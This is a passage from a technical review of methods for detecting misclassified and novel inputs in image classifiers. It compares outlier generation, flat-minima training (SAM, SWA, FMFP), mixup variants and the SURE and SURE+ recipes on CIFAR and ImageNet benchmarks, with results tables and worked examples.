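Later work has mostly sought better outliers for novelty detection, often by generating them. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) blends labels instead of pixels. It prompts a diffusion model (an image generator that can draw a requested class) with two classes at once and uses the resulting hybrids as outliers. The hybrids are meant to be neither too close to the known classes nor too far from them. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) mixes the numerical representations of class names, combining known classes at the edge of the known set with the outlier concept nearest to each.

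Other methods use the classifier to guide the generator. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects known images whose features lie closest to a boundary between classes, pushes those features across it, and turns the results into pictures. On CIFAR-100 this cut average FPR95 for novelty from 40.31%, with the best earlier method, to 10.67%. *GOOD* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards sparse regions during sampling, without extra training, but the generator limits how varied its outliers can be. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that generated pictures work better than outliers made directly in feature space, though realistic pictures remain hard to produce.

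Boundary outliers could improve or worsen misclassification detection. Misclassified cats also lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, so training the network to be less confident there might expose more errors. But it would also lower confidence in the many cats there that the network labels correctly. If a generated "outlier" is a plausible cat, training penalises a correct answer. The ablation in *OpenMix* suggests that the effect would also depend on how the outliers are labelled. A useful experiment would give the same generated images a uniform label in one network and a reject class in another, then measure both AUROCs.

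In *Breaking the Limits of Reliable Prediction via Generated Data*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use generators to enlarge the training set itself. On tasks that include detecting misclassifications and novelty, a small ResNet-18 trained with enough generated images sometimes matched a vision transformer pre-trained on a large real dataset.

Tests from 2026 do little to change the assessment of OpenMix. Shin and Kim mention it but compare their score only with 19 post-hoc scores. Li and colleagues evaluate a related method based on PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and other synthetic patterns and keeps the original labels. On CIFAR-100, PixMix alone slightly worsened the AURC for errors and novelty combined, from 202.4 to 210.4 with near novelty and from 367.6 to 374.2 with far novelty. Added to a stronger training recipe, their variant improved this AURC from 181.9 to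 173.5 with near novelty and from 368.0 to 314.0 with far novelty, and raised accuracy from 80.79% to 81.66%. Mixing in foreign images can therefore help with both kinds of failure even without a reject class, but the benefit depends on the rest of the training.

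## Flat minima: better training as a gain on both tasks

OpenMix adds new images and a new output to training. Flat-minima training keeps the ordinary images, labels and loss, and changes only the network's final weights. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) proposed it for detecting errors in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, and Zhu and colleagues extended it to novelty in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. If it improves both rankings, the trade-off seen with OE comes from particular training methods and is not inevitable.

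### Accuracy rises while error AUROC falls

The idea started from the observation that, late in training a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising but error AUROC began to fall. Zhu and colleagues call this "reliable overfitting" and report it for other networks and datasets too. Stopping early would keep the higher AUROC, but accuracy is much lower at that stage.

A falling error AUROC is ambiguous when accuracy is rising, as it was when retraining corrected the blurred cat. The flat-minimum method described below resolves this ambiguity for this network. It reached almost the same accuracy as ordinary training (94.36% against 94.30%) with an error AUROC almost four points higher, so a better ranking was possible at that accuracy than ordinary training produced.

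Rescaling the trained network's confidence does not recover this ranking. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by one constant. It raised a ResNet110's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 90.76% to 90.88%, even with the constant fitted to the test images.

### Two ways to look for a flat minimum

A minimum is a point where every small change to the weights raises the training loss. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one. Suppose a network has a single weight, and the loss at a distance $w$ from its best value is $\frac{a}{2}w^2$. Moving the weight by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.005 if $a = 4$ and by 0.5 if $a = 400$. Ordinary training does not distinguish between these minima because the loss is the same at both.

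Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does distinguish them, because it minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it by stepping a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights:

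$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \hat\epsilon)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The gradient has length 5, so SAM first adds $(0.06, 0.08)$ to the weights. If the gradient at that new point is $(5, 4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, SAM subtracts $(0.5, 0.4)$ from the original weights, whereas ordinary training would subtract $(0.3, 0.4)$. Each SAM update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

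Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's weights from several points late in training, without changing how each update is made. If one weight is 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9 at three such points, the final network uses 1.1. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, which keeps the weights moving around a region of low loss, and their average tends to lie nearer the middle of that region. The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

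FMFP, short for "flat minima for failure prediction", combines the two:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of training images.
2. Step a distance $\rho$ along it to the approximate worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient at that point and use it to update the original weights.
4. Once averaging has begun, add the current weights to the average at the end of each cycle: $\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow (s\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + \theta)/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the number of sets already included.
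5. After the last update, use $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ as the network's weights.

On CIFAR, Zhu and colleagues trained networks the ordinary way for 120 of the usual 200 passes through the training data, then switched to SWA or FMFP. FMFP therefore replaces only the later part of training, when the ranking of errors gets worse.

### Results for misclassification detection

With ResNet110, FMFP raised error AUROC from 90.13% to 94.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.91% to 87.38% on CIFAR-100. With WideResNet, error AUROC rose from 93.14% to 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.50% to 89.91% on CIFAR-100. The table lists AURC for each method, and E-AURC for ordinary training and FMFP.

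| Dataset and network | AURC, standard | AURC, SAM | AURC, SWA | AURC, FMFP | E-AURC, standard | E-AURC, FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.52 | 4.93 | 5.79 | 5.33 | 7.87 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.76 | 2.97 | 2.58 | 2.28 | 3.91 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.66 | 4.19 | 4.87 | 4.09 | 4.27 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.05 | 74.09 | 69.01 | 67.08 | 49.71 | 34.55 |
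| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 46.84 | 42.43 | 38.10 | 36.99 | 27.01 | 20.05 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.11 | 59.51 | 56.16 | 53.17 | 37.25 | 28.93 |

Better ranking accounts for at least about 90% of FMFP's AURC improvement on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on CIFAR-100. The rest comes from higher accuracy. FMFP also had a lower AURC than OpenMix in all six cases, without using outliers. It also had a lower AURC than CRL, a training loss designed for ranking errors.

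The combination is not always best. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, SAM alone had a lower AURC (4.93 against 5.33), although more than half of that difference comes from SAM's higher accuracy. SAM also accepted fewer errors at the strict threshold (FPR95 of 33.19% against 39.37%). Zhu and colleagues' earlier experiments included a fourth network, ConvMixer. With this network, SWA alone did slightly better than FMFP on CIFAR-10 (4.68 against 4.98), but on CIFAR-100 FMFP reached 57.15, well below both SAM (64.47) and SWA (69.73).

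On CIFAR-100, the gains are smaller in FPR95, the share of errors accepted when 95% of correct predictions are kept, than in AURC. FPR95 fell from 65.65% to 61.49% for ResNet110, but by only 0.4 points for WideResNet and 1.4 for DenseNet, both within the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, FMFP raised error AUROC from 86.22% to 87.71% for a ResNet-50, but by only 0.4 points for a ResNet-18, whose AURC improved mostly because its accuracy rose.

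The gains were larger on degraded images. On the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images as in the OpenMix tests, ResNet110's error AUROC rose from 79.92% to 85.20%, similar to OpenMix's 84.98%. On images strongly blurred by poor focus, much like the blurred cat, it rose by 13 points. FMFP also helped when some classes had far fewer training images than others, where CRL often made error detection worse.

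### Results for novelty detection

FMFP improved novelty detection less consistently. The next table gives average novelty AUROC in percent over the same six sets of novel images. It includes a second confidence score, the energy, which Zhu and colleagues computed from the logits of the same trained networks.

| Dataset and network | Standard, MSP | FMFP, MSP | Standard, energy | FMFP, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
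| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 89.85 | 93.83 | 91.15 | 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.32 | 96.22 | 93.58 | 98.08 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 91.55 | 94.88 | 93.45 | 96.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.21 | 72.92 | 76.43 | 80.22 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.96 | 81.54 | 79.89 | 88.46 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.79 | 71.30 | 80.87 | 79.81 |

With MSP as the score, FMFP improved both tasks for every network on CIFAR-10 and for WideResNet on CIFAR-100, so improving one task does not have to harm the other. On CIFAR-10, it achieved at least half of OE's novelty gain without using outliers. For ResNet110 and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, however, error AUROC rose while novelty AUROC fell, the reverse of OE's effect. The novelty results don't include the spread between runs, so ResNet110's 1.3-point fall may be noise, but DenseNet's 5.5-point fall is less likely to be.

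Part of these losses may be a side effect of detecting errors better. If FMFP lowers the confidence of errors, more of them score below novel images, and novelty AUROC falls. This effect is small on CIFAR-10, where errors make up less than 6% of the known images, but could be larger for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, where they make up about 24%. A fall of 5 to 10 points in the chance that an error outscores a novel image would be enough to explain that network's loss. Such a fall would not harm a system that should hand over both errors and novel images.

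DenseNet would need a fall of more than 25 points, so its confidence on novel images probably rose relative to correct predictions as well. Comparing novel images separately with correct predictions and with errors, as Cen and colleagues did for OE, would show whether it did.

The energy score recovers much of the missing novelty detection. When it was used, only DenseNet on CIFAR-100 did worse after FMFP than after ordinary training, and WideResNet came within two points of OE on both datasets. But energy is a poor score for detecting errors. For a ResNet110 trained ordinarily on CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with energy lowered error AUROC from 84.91% to 76.80%. Getting both gains would therefore require MSP for errors and energy for novelty.

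### From wide margins to better ranking

Zhu and colleagues connect flatness to error detection through the margin between the top two classes. Suppose one correctly classified image has top logits of 5 and 3, and another has 5 and 4.9. A weight change that moves each logit by up to 0.5 can flip the second prediction but not the first. At a flat minimum, small weight changes flip few correct predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect correct predictions at flat minima to have wide margins, and the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions to be larger.

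The last step does not follow from the others, because a wrong prediction can also have a wide margin. If the blurred cat has a logit of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the network still labels it "dog" after the same small change. Flatness describes the loss on training images, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly, so it does not directly limit how confident the network is in its test errors.

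To fill this gap, they cite theoretical work linking flat minima to features that depend less on irrelevant details. A network with such features should be less likely to assign high confidence to a wrong class. They do not measure this, but the confidence scores are consistent with it. FMFP lowered confidence in errors and largely preserved confidence in correct predictions, which OE had lowered.

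### The PAC-Bayes bound

A second argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Let $\hat L(w)$ be the average loss on $n$ training images for weights $w$, and $L(w)$ the expected loss on new images of the known classes. Let $v$ be a random change to the weights, normally distributed with standard deviation $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ for each weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

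$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w+v)] \le \hat L(w) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_v[\hat L(w+v)] - \hat L(w)\Big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{2\alpha^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The term in large brackets is the average rise in training loss when the weights change at random, which is one measure of sharpness. A flatter minimum makes this term smaller, which lowers the limit on expected loss. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flat minima bring the network closer to the ideal classifier, which should improve both error detection and novelty detection.

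The bound is too loose to support much by itself. In a network with a million weights, the random change is typically $1000\alpha$ times as long as $w$. Keeping it to a tenth of the length of $w$ requires $\alpha = 0.0001$, and with 50,000 training images the last term is then about 126. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Zhu and colleagues print $\alpha$ where the derivation gives $\alpha^2$, but the term is still about 1.3 with the printed $\alpha$.

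A tighter bound would still limit only the average loss. In the six-prediction example, the classifier gets two of the six images wrong whether its AURC is 186.1 or 88.9, the value for a perfect ranking, so a limit on its error rate does not determine which AURC it achieves.

Test results better support the claim about errors. FMFP reduced ResNet110's cross-entropy on test images by 39% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy is lowest when a network outputs the true class probabilities, so these reductions suggest more accurate probabilities, which should rank errors better.

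They don't necessarily rank novel inputs better, though. In the example of cats and dogs on a line, even the exact class probabilities ranked novel inputs worse than chance. Neither the bound nor the test loss covers images far from the known classes, so the mixed novelty results on CIFAR-100 are unsurprising.

FMFP's results are also compatible with the conflict between the two ideal rules. That conflict limits how well one score can do both tasks, but ordinary networks fall short of the limit, so better training can improve both rankings before a trade-off becomes unavoidable.

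### Flatness, averaging or less overconfidence

SAM and SWA each improved error detection when used alone, so neither is necessary for the gain. Flatness may be one thing they have in common, but Zhu and colleagues infer it from the choice of method and report no sharpness measurements. Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can make the minimum sharper without changing any output. The ranking of errors therefore stays the same, so raw sharpness cannot determine it.

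Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, note that even the link between flatness and accuracy on new data remains disputed. They explain SAM's effect on confidence in another way. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label at the current weights and $\tilde p$ the lower probability at SAM's perturbed weights. For a single training image, under assumptions about how the loss curves, they show that

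$$\ell(\tilde\theta) \ge \ell(\theta) - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at each set of weights and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. Since $\lambda$ is greater than 1, reducing the perturbed loss tends to increase $H(p)$ and discourages probabilities very close to 1. If the perturbation lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, $\lambda$ is 5. If it lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55, $\lambda$ is only 1.125. In a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues found this pressure to be stronger at the end of training than at the start, so it acts when error AUROC would otherwise fall.

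Their work concerns calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy on average. Calibration can improve without the ranking improving. They compare SAM's effect to that of focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, focal loss slightly lowered error AUROC in five of six cases, so a general reduction in overconfidence is unlikely to explain SAM's gain in ranking.

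Averaging weights could help for reasons unrelated to flatness. Kim and colleagues also ranked errors better by averaging the outputs of five ordinary networks, and averaging weights may imitate this with less computation. SWA raised ResNet110's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points even though accuracy fell from 94.30% to 94.10%. But SWA also changes the learning-rate schedule, and Zhu and colleagues do not report a network trained with that schedule and no averaging. Testing such a network, and averaging the saved networks' outputs instead of their weights, would separate the possible causes.

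In 2026, Li and colleagues varied both parts within a larger training recipe for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. When they replaced SWA with an exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence, AURC for errors and far novelty combined worsened from 352.5 to 420.1, while AURC for errors and near novelty combined improved slightly, from 187.3 to 185.3. The far-novelty increase was largely due to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics stored during training. Recomputing those statistics for the averaged weights brought the far-novelty figure back down to 355.6.

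Replacing SAM with a newer variant then improved the combined AURC with near novelty from 183.6 to 181.9 but worsened it with far novelty from 355.6 to 368.0. Li and colleagues never removed only SAM or only averaging, so we can't tell from their experiment which matters more. Their results do show that a technical detail of averaging can change far-novelty detection considerably with little change in accuracy, which stayed between 80.5% and 80.8% throughout.

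## Mixup variants and combined recipes

The training recipe that Li and colleagues varied in 2026 also blends known images with one another, which is called mixup. Mixup needs no outliers and usually raises accuracy, but researchers disagree about how it affects confidence scores. An early paper recommended it for tasks where uncertainty matters, while later ones found that it makes errors and novel images harder to detect. The disagreement comes partly from differences in how strongly researchers mix the images, whether they also train the network on clean ones, and which measure they report.

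### Three ways to mix known images

Mixup blends images and labels as OpenMix does, but both images come from known classes and there is no reject class. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.9$, a cat blended with a dog gets the label 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "dog". The weight is drawn from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, and a small $\alpha$ gives blends that are nearly pure. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tuned $\alpha$ for accuracy and chose 0.3 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet. At 0.3, over half of the blends are at least 90% one image, and the larger share averages 0.87. The network is still almost never trained on a clean image with a full label.

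RegMixup, the method they propose, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds the blends as a second part. If $\tilde{x}$ is a blend of images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \eta\,\big[-\lambda\log p_{y_i}(\tilde{x}) - (1-\lambda)\log p_{y_j}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

They set $\eta$ to 1. With clean images always present, tuning led to much heavier mixing ($\alpha = 20$ on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), so most blends are close to half and half.

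CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with a patch from another, so each pixel still comes from a single image, and splits the label in proportion to area. If a dog patch covers 30% of a cat image, the label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".

### Lower confidence on known and novel images alike

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that mixup brought confidence closer to accuracy on average and made networks less prone to overconfident predictions on novel images and random noise. The improvement in calibration disappeared when they mixed the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer class instead of a soft label.

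Pinto and colleagues found that mixup made novelty harder to detect. Both findings can be true, because lower confidence on novel images improves detection only if the network stays confident on known images. Suppose an ordinary network gives a known cat image an MSP of 0.99 and a novel truck image 0.90, and a mixup network gives them 0.80 and 0.82. The mixup network is less overconfident about the truck but scores it higher than the cat.

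Pinto and colleagues looked for this effect by taking 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and making 20 blends of each pair, ranging from one pure image to the other. An ordinary WideResNet made confident predictions across almost the whole range. A mixup network's predictions were uncertain almost everywhere, even near the pure images. A RegMixup network's predictions were confident at both ends and uncertain in between.

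Mixup lowered novelty AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, and RegMixup raised it in all 12. The comparisons covered two networks, two known datasets, and three novel datasets for each known one. The largest drop with mixup was from 96.00% to 87.53%, for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, while RegMixup reached 96.72% in the same comparison.

### Fewer errors, but not a better ranking

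Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on misclassification detection in *OpenMix*, with three runs per network.

| Dataset and network | Error AUROC, standard | Error AUROC, mixup | Error AUROC, RegMixup | AURC, standard | AURC, mixup | AURC, RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 86.21 | 89.40 | 9.52 | 16.27 | 7.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.79 | 92.31 | 4.76 | 5.30 | 3.36 |
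| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.87 | 92.02 | 5.66 | 9.55 | 5.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 84.60 | 84.80 | 89.05 | 87.39 | 75.76 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 87.61 | 88.33 | 46.84 | 46.91 | 40.36 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 86.09 | 87.14 | 66.11 | 63.76 | 55.81 |

Mixup lowered error AUROC in every row, by two to four points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on CIFAR-100. RegMixup lowered it slightly in five of the six rows but improved AURC in all six. Whether RegMixup appears to help detect errors therefore depends on which of the two metrics is reported.

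For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, RegMixup's improvement in AURC comes mainly from accuracy, which rose from 94.30% to 95.10%, reducing errors from 57 to 49 per 1,000 images. If the remaining errors were spread through the ranking as before, AURC would fall roughly in proportion, from 9.52 to about 8.2. This accounts for four fifths of the improvement, and the rest is smaller than the variation between runs. Under E-AURC, accuracy would account for only about a quarter, because that metric treats each corrected error as if it had ranked last. Mixup also raised accuracy slightly, to 94.69%, but its ranking was so much worse that AURC rose to 16.27.

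FPR95, the share of errors accepted along with 95% of correct predictions, gives the opposite order for the same network. It fell from 43.33% with ordinary training to 40.71% with mixup and rose to 50.91% with RegMixup. After mixup, the errors above this threshold must have outscored at least 26% of correct predictions on average, compared with at most 23% after ordinary training and at most 21% after RegMixup. So mixup moved some errors far up the ranking, much as label smoothing does, while RegMixup left more errors just above the threshold.

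The preferred method also depends on how many predictions the system rejects. When Zhu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share rejected, the curves for mixup and RegMixup crossed the curve for ordinary training. A network that makes fewer errors has an advantage when the system accepts nearly everything, but it can lose that advantage at stricter thresholds if it makes its remaining errors with high confidence.

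*SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with RegMixup on five networks. On CIFAR-10, RegMixup raised error AUROC for a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet and lowered it for VGG, DenseNet and DeiT-B, a pre-trained vision transformer. Only the drops for VGG (0.8 points) and DeiT-B (1.5 points) were clearly larger than the variation between runs. For the WideResNet, RegMixup cut FPR95 from 35.95% to 26.16%, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw it rise from 30.15% to 37.48%. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules and amounts of training data, so RegMixup's effect on the ranking may depend on such details.

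### Why known images lose more of their top logit

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) investigated why newer versions of some widely used networks in torchvision, a public library, were worse at detecting novelty. The library's updated training recipe raised a ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92% but cut its novelty AUROC, with the top logit as the score, from 83.02% to 72.84%.

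A ResNet-18 was trained repeatedly on 200 ImageNet classes, with one part of the new recipe added each time. Only label smoothing and mixup hurt novelty detection much. Erasing parts of images, distorting them, training for longer and averaging weights had little effect. Mixup lowered novelty AUROC from 87.00% to 84.00% while raising accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87%.

Soft labels weaken the upward push that training gives the top logit. This would do no harm if every top logit shrank by the same percentage, but Xiong and colleagues measured a larger relative fall for known images than for novel ones. If a known image has top logit $s_{\text{in}}$ and a novel one $s_{\text{out}}$, and these shrink by the fractions $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$, the known image ranks higher only if

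$$(1-r_{\text{in}})\,s_{\text{in}} > (1-r_{\text{out}})\,s_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose a cat's top logit is 10 and a truck's is 8. If the first shrinks by 40% and the second by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, so the truck now has the higher logit. In their smoothing analysis, Xia and colleagues describe a similar effect within the known classes, where the top logit shrinks most for predictions that are likely to be correct.

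This explanation applies most directly to scores built on the size of the logits. MSP falls only if the gaps between the logits shrink too. No part of the recipe changed the AUROC of a score based on feature distances by more than about one point. Most of the harm to the top-logit score came from the last layer, since retraining only that layer of the updated ResNet50, without mixup or smoothing, raised the score's AUROC from 72.84% to 83.08%. The retraining lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

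RegMixup avoided the drop in the ResNet-18 experiment, with a novelty AUROC of 86.97% and an accuracy of 87.58%, but it did not improve on ordinary training, although it had done so for Pinto and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues found that the top logits of RegMixup's blended images were still too close to those of clean images. They added a loss term that pushes these logits apart, most strongly for half-and-half blends, and reached 87.72%.

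### Errors and novel images pooled

Li and colleagues (2026) compared mixup, RegMixup and CutMix using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The near-novelty images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-novelty images showed handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table averages three runs and uses MSP throughout. Combined AURC counts both errors and accepted novel images as failures. The table also includes AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image and keeps its label.

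| Training | Accuracy | AURC, known classes | Novelty AUROC, near | Novelty AUROC, far | Combined AURC, near | Combined AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.32 | 61.64 | 80.82 | 79.31 | 202 | 368 |
| Mixup | 78.47 | 57.15 | 80.54 | 79.25 | 199 | 358 |
| RegMixup | 79.35 | 51.71 | 81.11 | 76.69 | 184 | 399 |
| CutMix | 77.81 | 68.68 | 77.66 | 76.49 | 258 | 427 |
| AugMix | 76.98 | 60.45 | 79.66 | 79.47 | 212 | 342 |

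The near and far columns of combined AURC cannot be compared with each other, because the measure also depends on how many novel images each test contains.

RegMixup shows the clearest trade-off. It lowered AURC on the known classes by about 10, with about half of that coming from higher accuracy, and left near-novelty detection almost unchanged. But far-novelty AUROC fell by 2.6 points, more than twice the standard deviation between runs. Combined AURC improved by 18 when the test included near novelty, mostly because of the gain on known images, but worsened by 31 when it included far novelty.

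This contradicts the results of Pinto and colleagues. After training on CIFAR-100, their RegMixup networks were 6 to 10 points better than ordinary ones at recognising house numbers as novel. Pinto and colleagues used larger networks, trained them for longer and usually scored novelty by the entropy of all the probabilities instead of MSP. Any of these differences could matter, and neither experiment isolates them.

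Mixup did little harm here. It slightly improved combined AURC on both tests and lost only 0.3 points on near novelty. This agrees with the table from *OpenMix*, where mixup hurt the ranking of errors much less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

CutMix had the worst combined AURC on both tests despite slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training. Its AURC on the known classes rose by 7, but this rise is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was also 7. Its novelty AUROC fell by about three points on both tests, which is slightly more than twice the standard deviation for near novelty but only one and a half times for far novelty. CutMix's earlier advantage on handwritten digits was measured with a different novelty score.

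### The five parts of SURE

SURE, a 2024 recipe, combines five existing techniques to detect errors. Two of them, sharpness-aware minimisation and weight averaging, make up FMFP. A third is RegMixup, with mixing weights drawn from Beta(10,10).

The fourth is the correctness ranking loss (CRL). During training it records the share $c_i$ of passes in which the network classified image $i$ correctly. For a pair of images with confidences $s_i$ and $s_j$, the loss is

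$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRL}} = \max\big(0,\; |c_i-c_j| - \operatorname{sign}(c_i-c_j)(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

Suppose the network has classified a sharp image of a cat correctly in 90% of training passes and a blurred one in 50%. If its confidences on them are 0.95 and 0.85, the loss is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, and it falls to zero when the confidence gap reaches 0.4. Training accuracy ends close to 100%, but the record of correct classifications across passes still shows which images took longest to learn.

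The fifth part is a cosine classifier, which changes how the last layer computes its logits. It compares only the direction of an image's features $f$ with the direction of each class's weights $w_k$:

$$z_k = \tau\,\frac{f \cdot w_k}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

Removing the length of the feature vectors makes $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ give the same logits, because they point the same way. LogitNorm is similar, but it removes the length of the logits instead.

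In an ablation on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues added these parts to a ResNet-18 separately and in combination. The table shows only error detection results.

| Training | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.87 | 87.00 | 69.44 |
| Cosine classifier | 74.05 | 86.82 | 78.14 |
| RegMixup | 76.99 | 87.71 | 63.09 |
| CRL | 76.42 | 88.07 | 62.78 |
| FMFP | 77.82 | 88.59 | 55.03 |
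| FMFP and RegMixup | 79.04 | 88.89 | 50.09 |
| SURE (all five parts) | 80.49 | 88.73 | 45.81 |

FMFP already achieved most of the improvement in ranking. The full recipe cut AURC by another 9 relative to FMFP, but raised error AUROC by only 0.14 points, less than the variation between runs. About two thirds of that AURC reduction came from higher accuracy. The cosine classifier hurt results on its own and helped only when combined with the other parts.

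Although SURE uses no outliers, it also had a lower AURC than OpenMix on both CIFAR datasets with the two networks where the paper compares them. Its one failure was with DeiT-B on CIFAR-10, where error AUROC fell from 95.76% to 94.37%, while FMFP alone raised it to 97.15%. RegMixup is a likely cause, since it produced almost the same drop on its own.

### From SURE to SURE+

In the 2026 test, SURE lowered AURC on the known classes from 61.64 to 44.59, but near-novelty AUROC fell from 80.82% to 79.23% and far-novelty AUROC from 79.31% to 74.24%. Outlier exposure had the opposite effect. SURE's combined AURC improved only from 202 to 199 with near novelty and worsened from 368 to 393 with far novelty.

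Li and colleagues, two of whom helped design SURE, then changed the recipe step by step. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AURC, known classes | Novelty AUROC, near | Novelty AUROC, far | Combined AURC, near | Combined AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 80.55 | 44.59 | 79.23 | 74.24 | 199 | 393 |
| Without cosine classifier | 80.36 | 44.66 | 80.50 | 76.42 | 188 | 368 |
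| Without CRL | 80.68 | 43.68 | 80.51 | 77.40 | 187 | 352 |
| New weight averaging, recomputed statistics | 80.54 | 43.72 | 80.91 | 77.69 | 184 | 356 |
| New sharpness-aware variant | 80.79 | 43.29 | 81.14 | 77.16 | 182 | 368 |
| With RegPixMix (SURE+) | 81.66 | 39.44 | 82.06 | 82.95 | 173 | 314 |

Removing the cosine classifier improved detection of both kinds of novelty and left error detection unchanged. Accuracy fell slightly, so better classification cannot explain the gain. One possible reason is that an ordinary last layer turns longer feature vectors into larger logits and a higher MSP. If novel images tend to have short feature vectors, the cosine classifier, which ignores length, discards useful evidence. Li and colleagues did not test this.

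Removing CRL did not raise AURC on the known classes, even though CRL is designed to rank errors. Far-novelty detection improved by a point, which is within the variation between runs. The new sharpness-aware variant also changed novelty AUROC by no more than that variation.

Combined AURC with far novelty fell by 79 points, and RegPixMix, the PixMix variant that mixes in synthetic patterns, accounts for 54 of them. Xiong and colleagues found that changing the images without softening the labels does little harm to novelty detection. Here it helped with both novelty detection and misclassification detection, and far-novelty AUROC rose by 5.8 points.

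Higher accuracy explains about half of RegPixMix's AURC gain on the known classes but very little of its novelty gain. Accuracy rose by 0.87 percentage points in this step. That increase would raise novelty AUROC by only 0.87 points even if every correct prediction scored above every novel image and every error scored below every novel image.

SURE+ improved on ordinary training in every column, but it improved error detection much more than near-novelty detection. Li and colleagues chose its components by how well they helped detect errors and novelty together, so a test on new data might show smaller gains. They also never tested SURE+ without RegMixup, which had lowered far-novelty AUROC when used alone. Doing so would show whether the recipe still sacrifices some novelty detection for accuracy.

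## Learning the two abilities one after the other

SURE+ trains all its parts together. *RCL* (Zhu et al.) argues that training for misclassification detection and novelty detection at the same time makes the two interfere. Its method trains a network for misclassification detection first, then adds novelty detection in a short second stage.

### How CRL ranks training images

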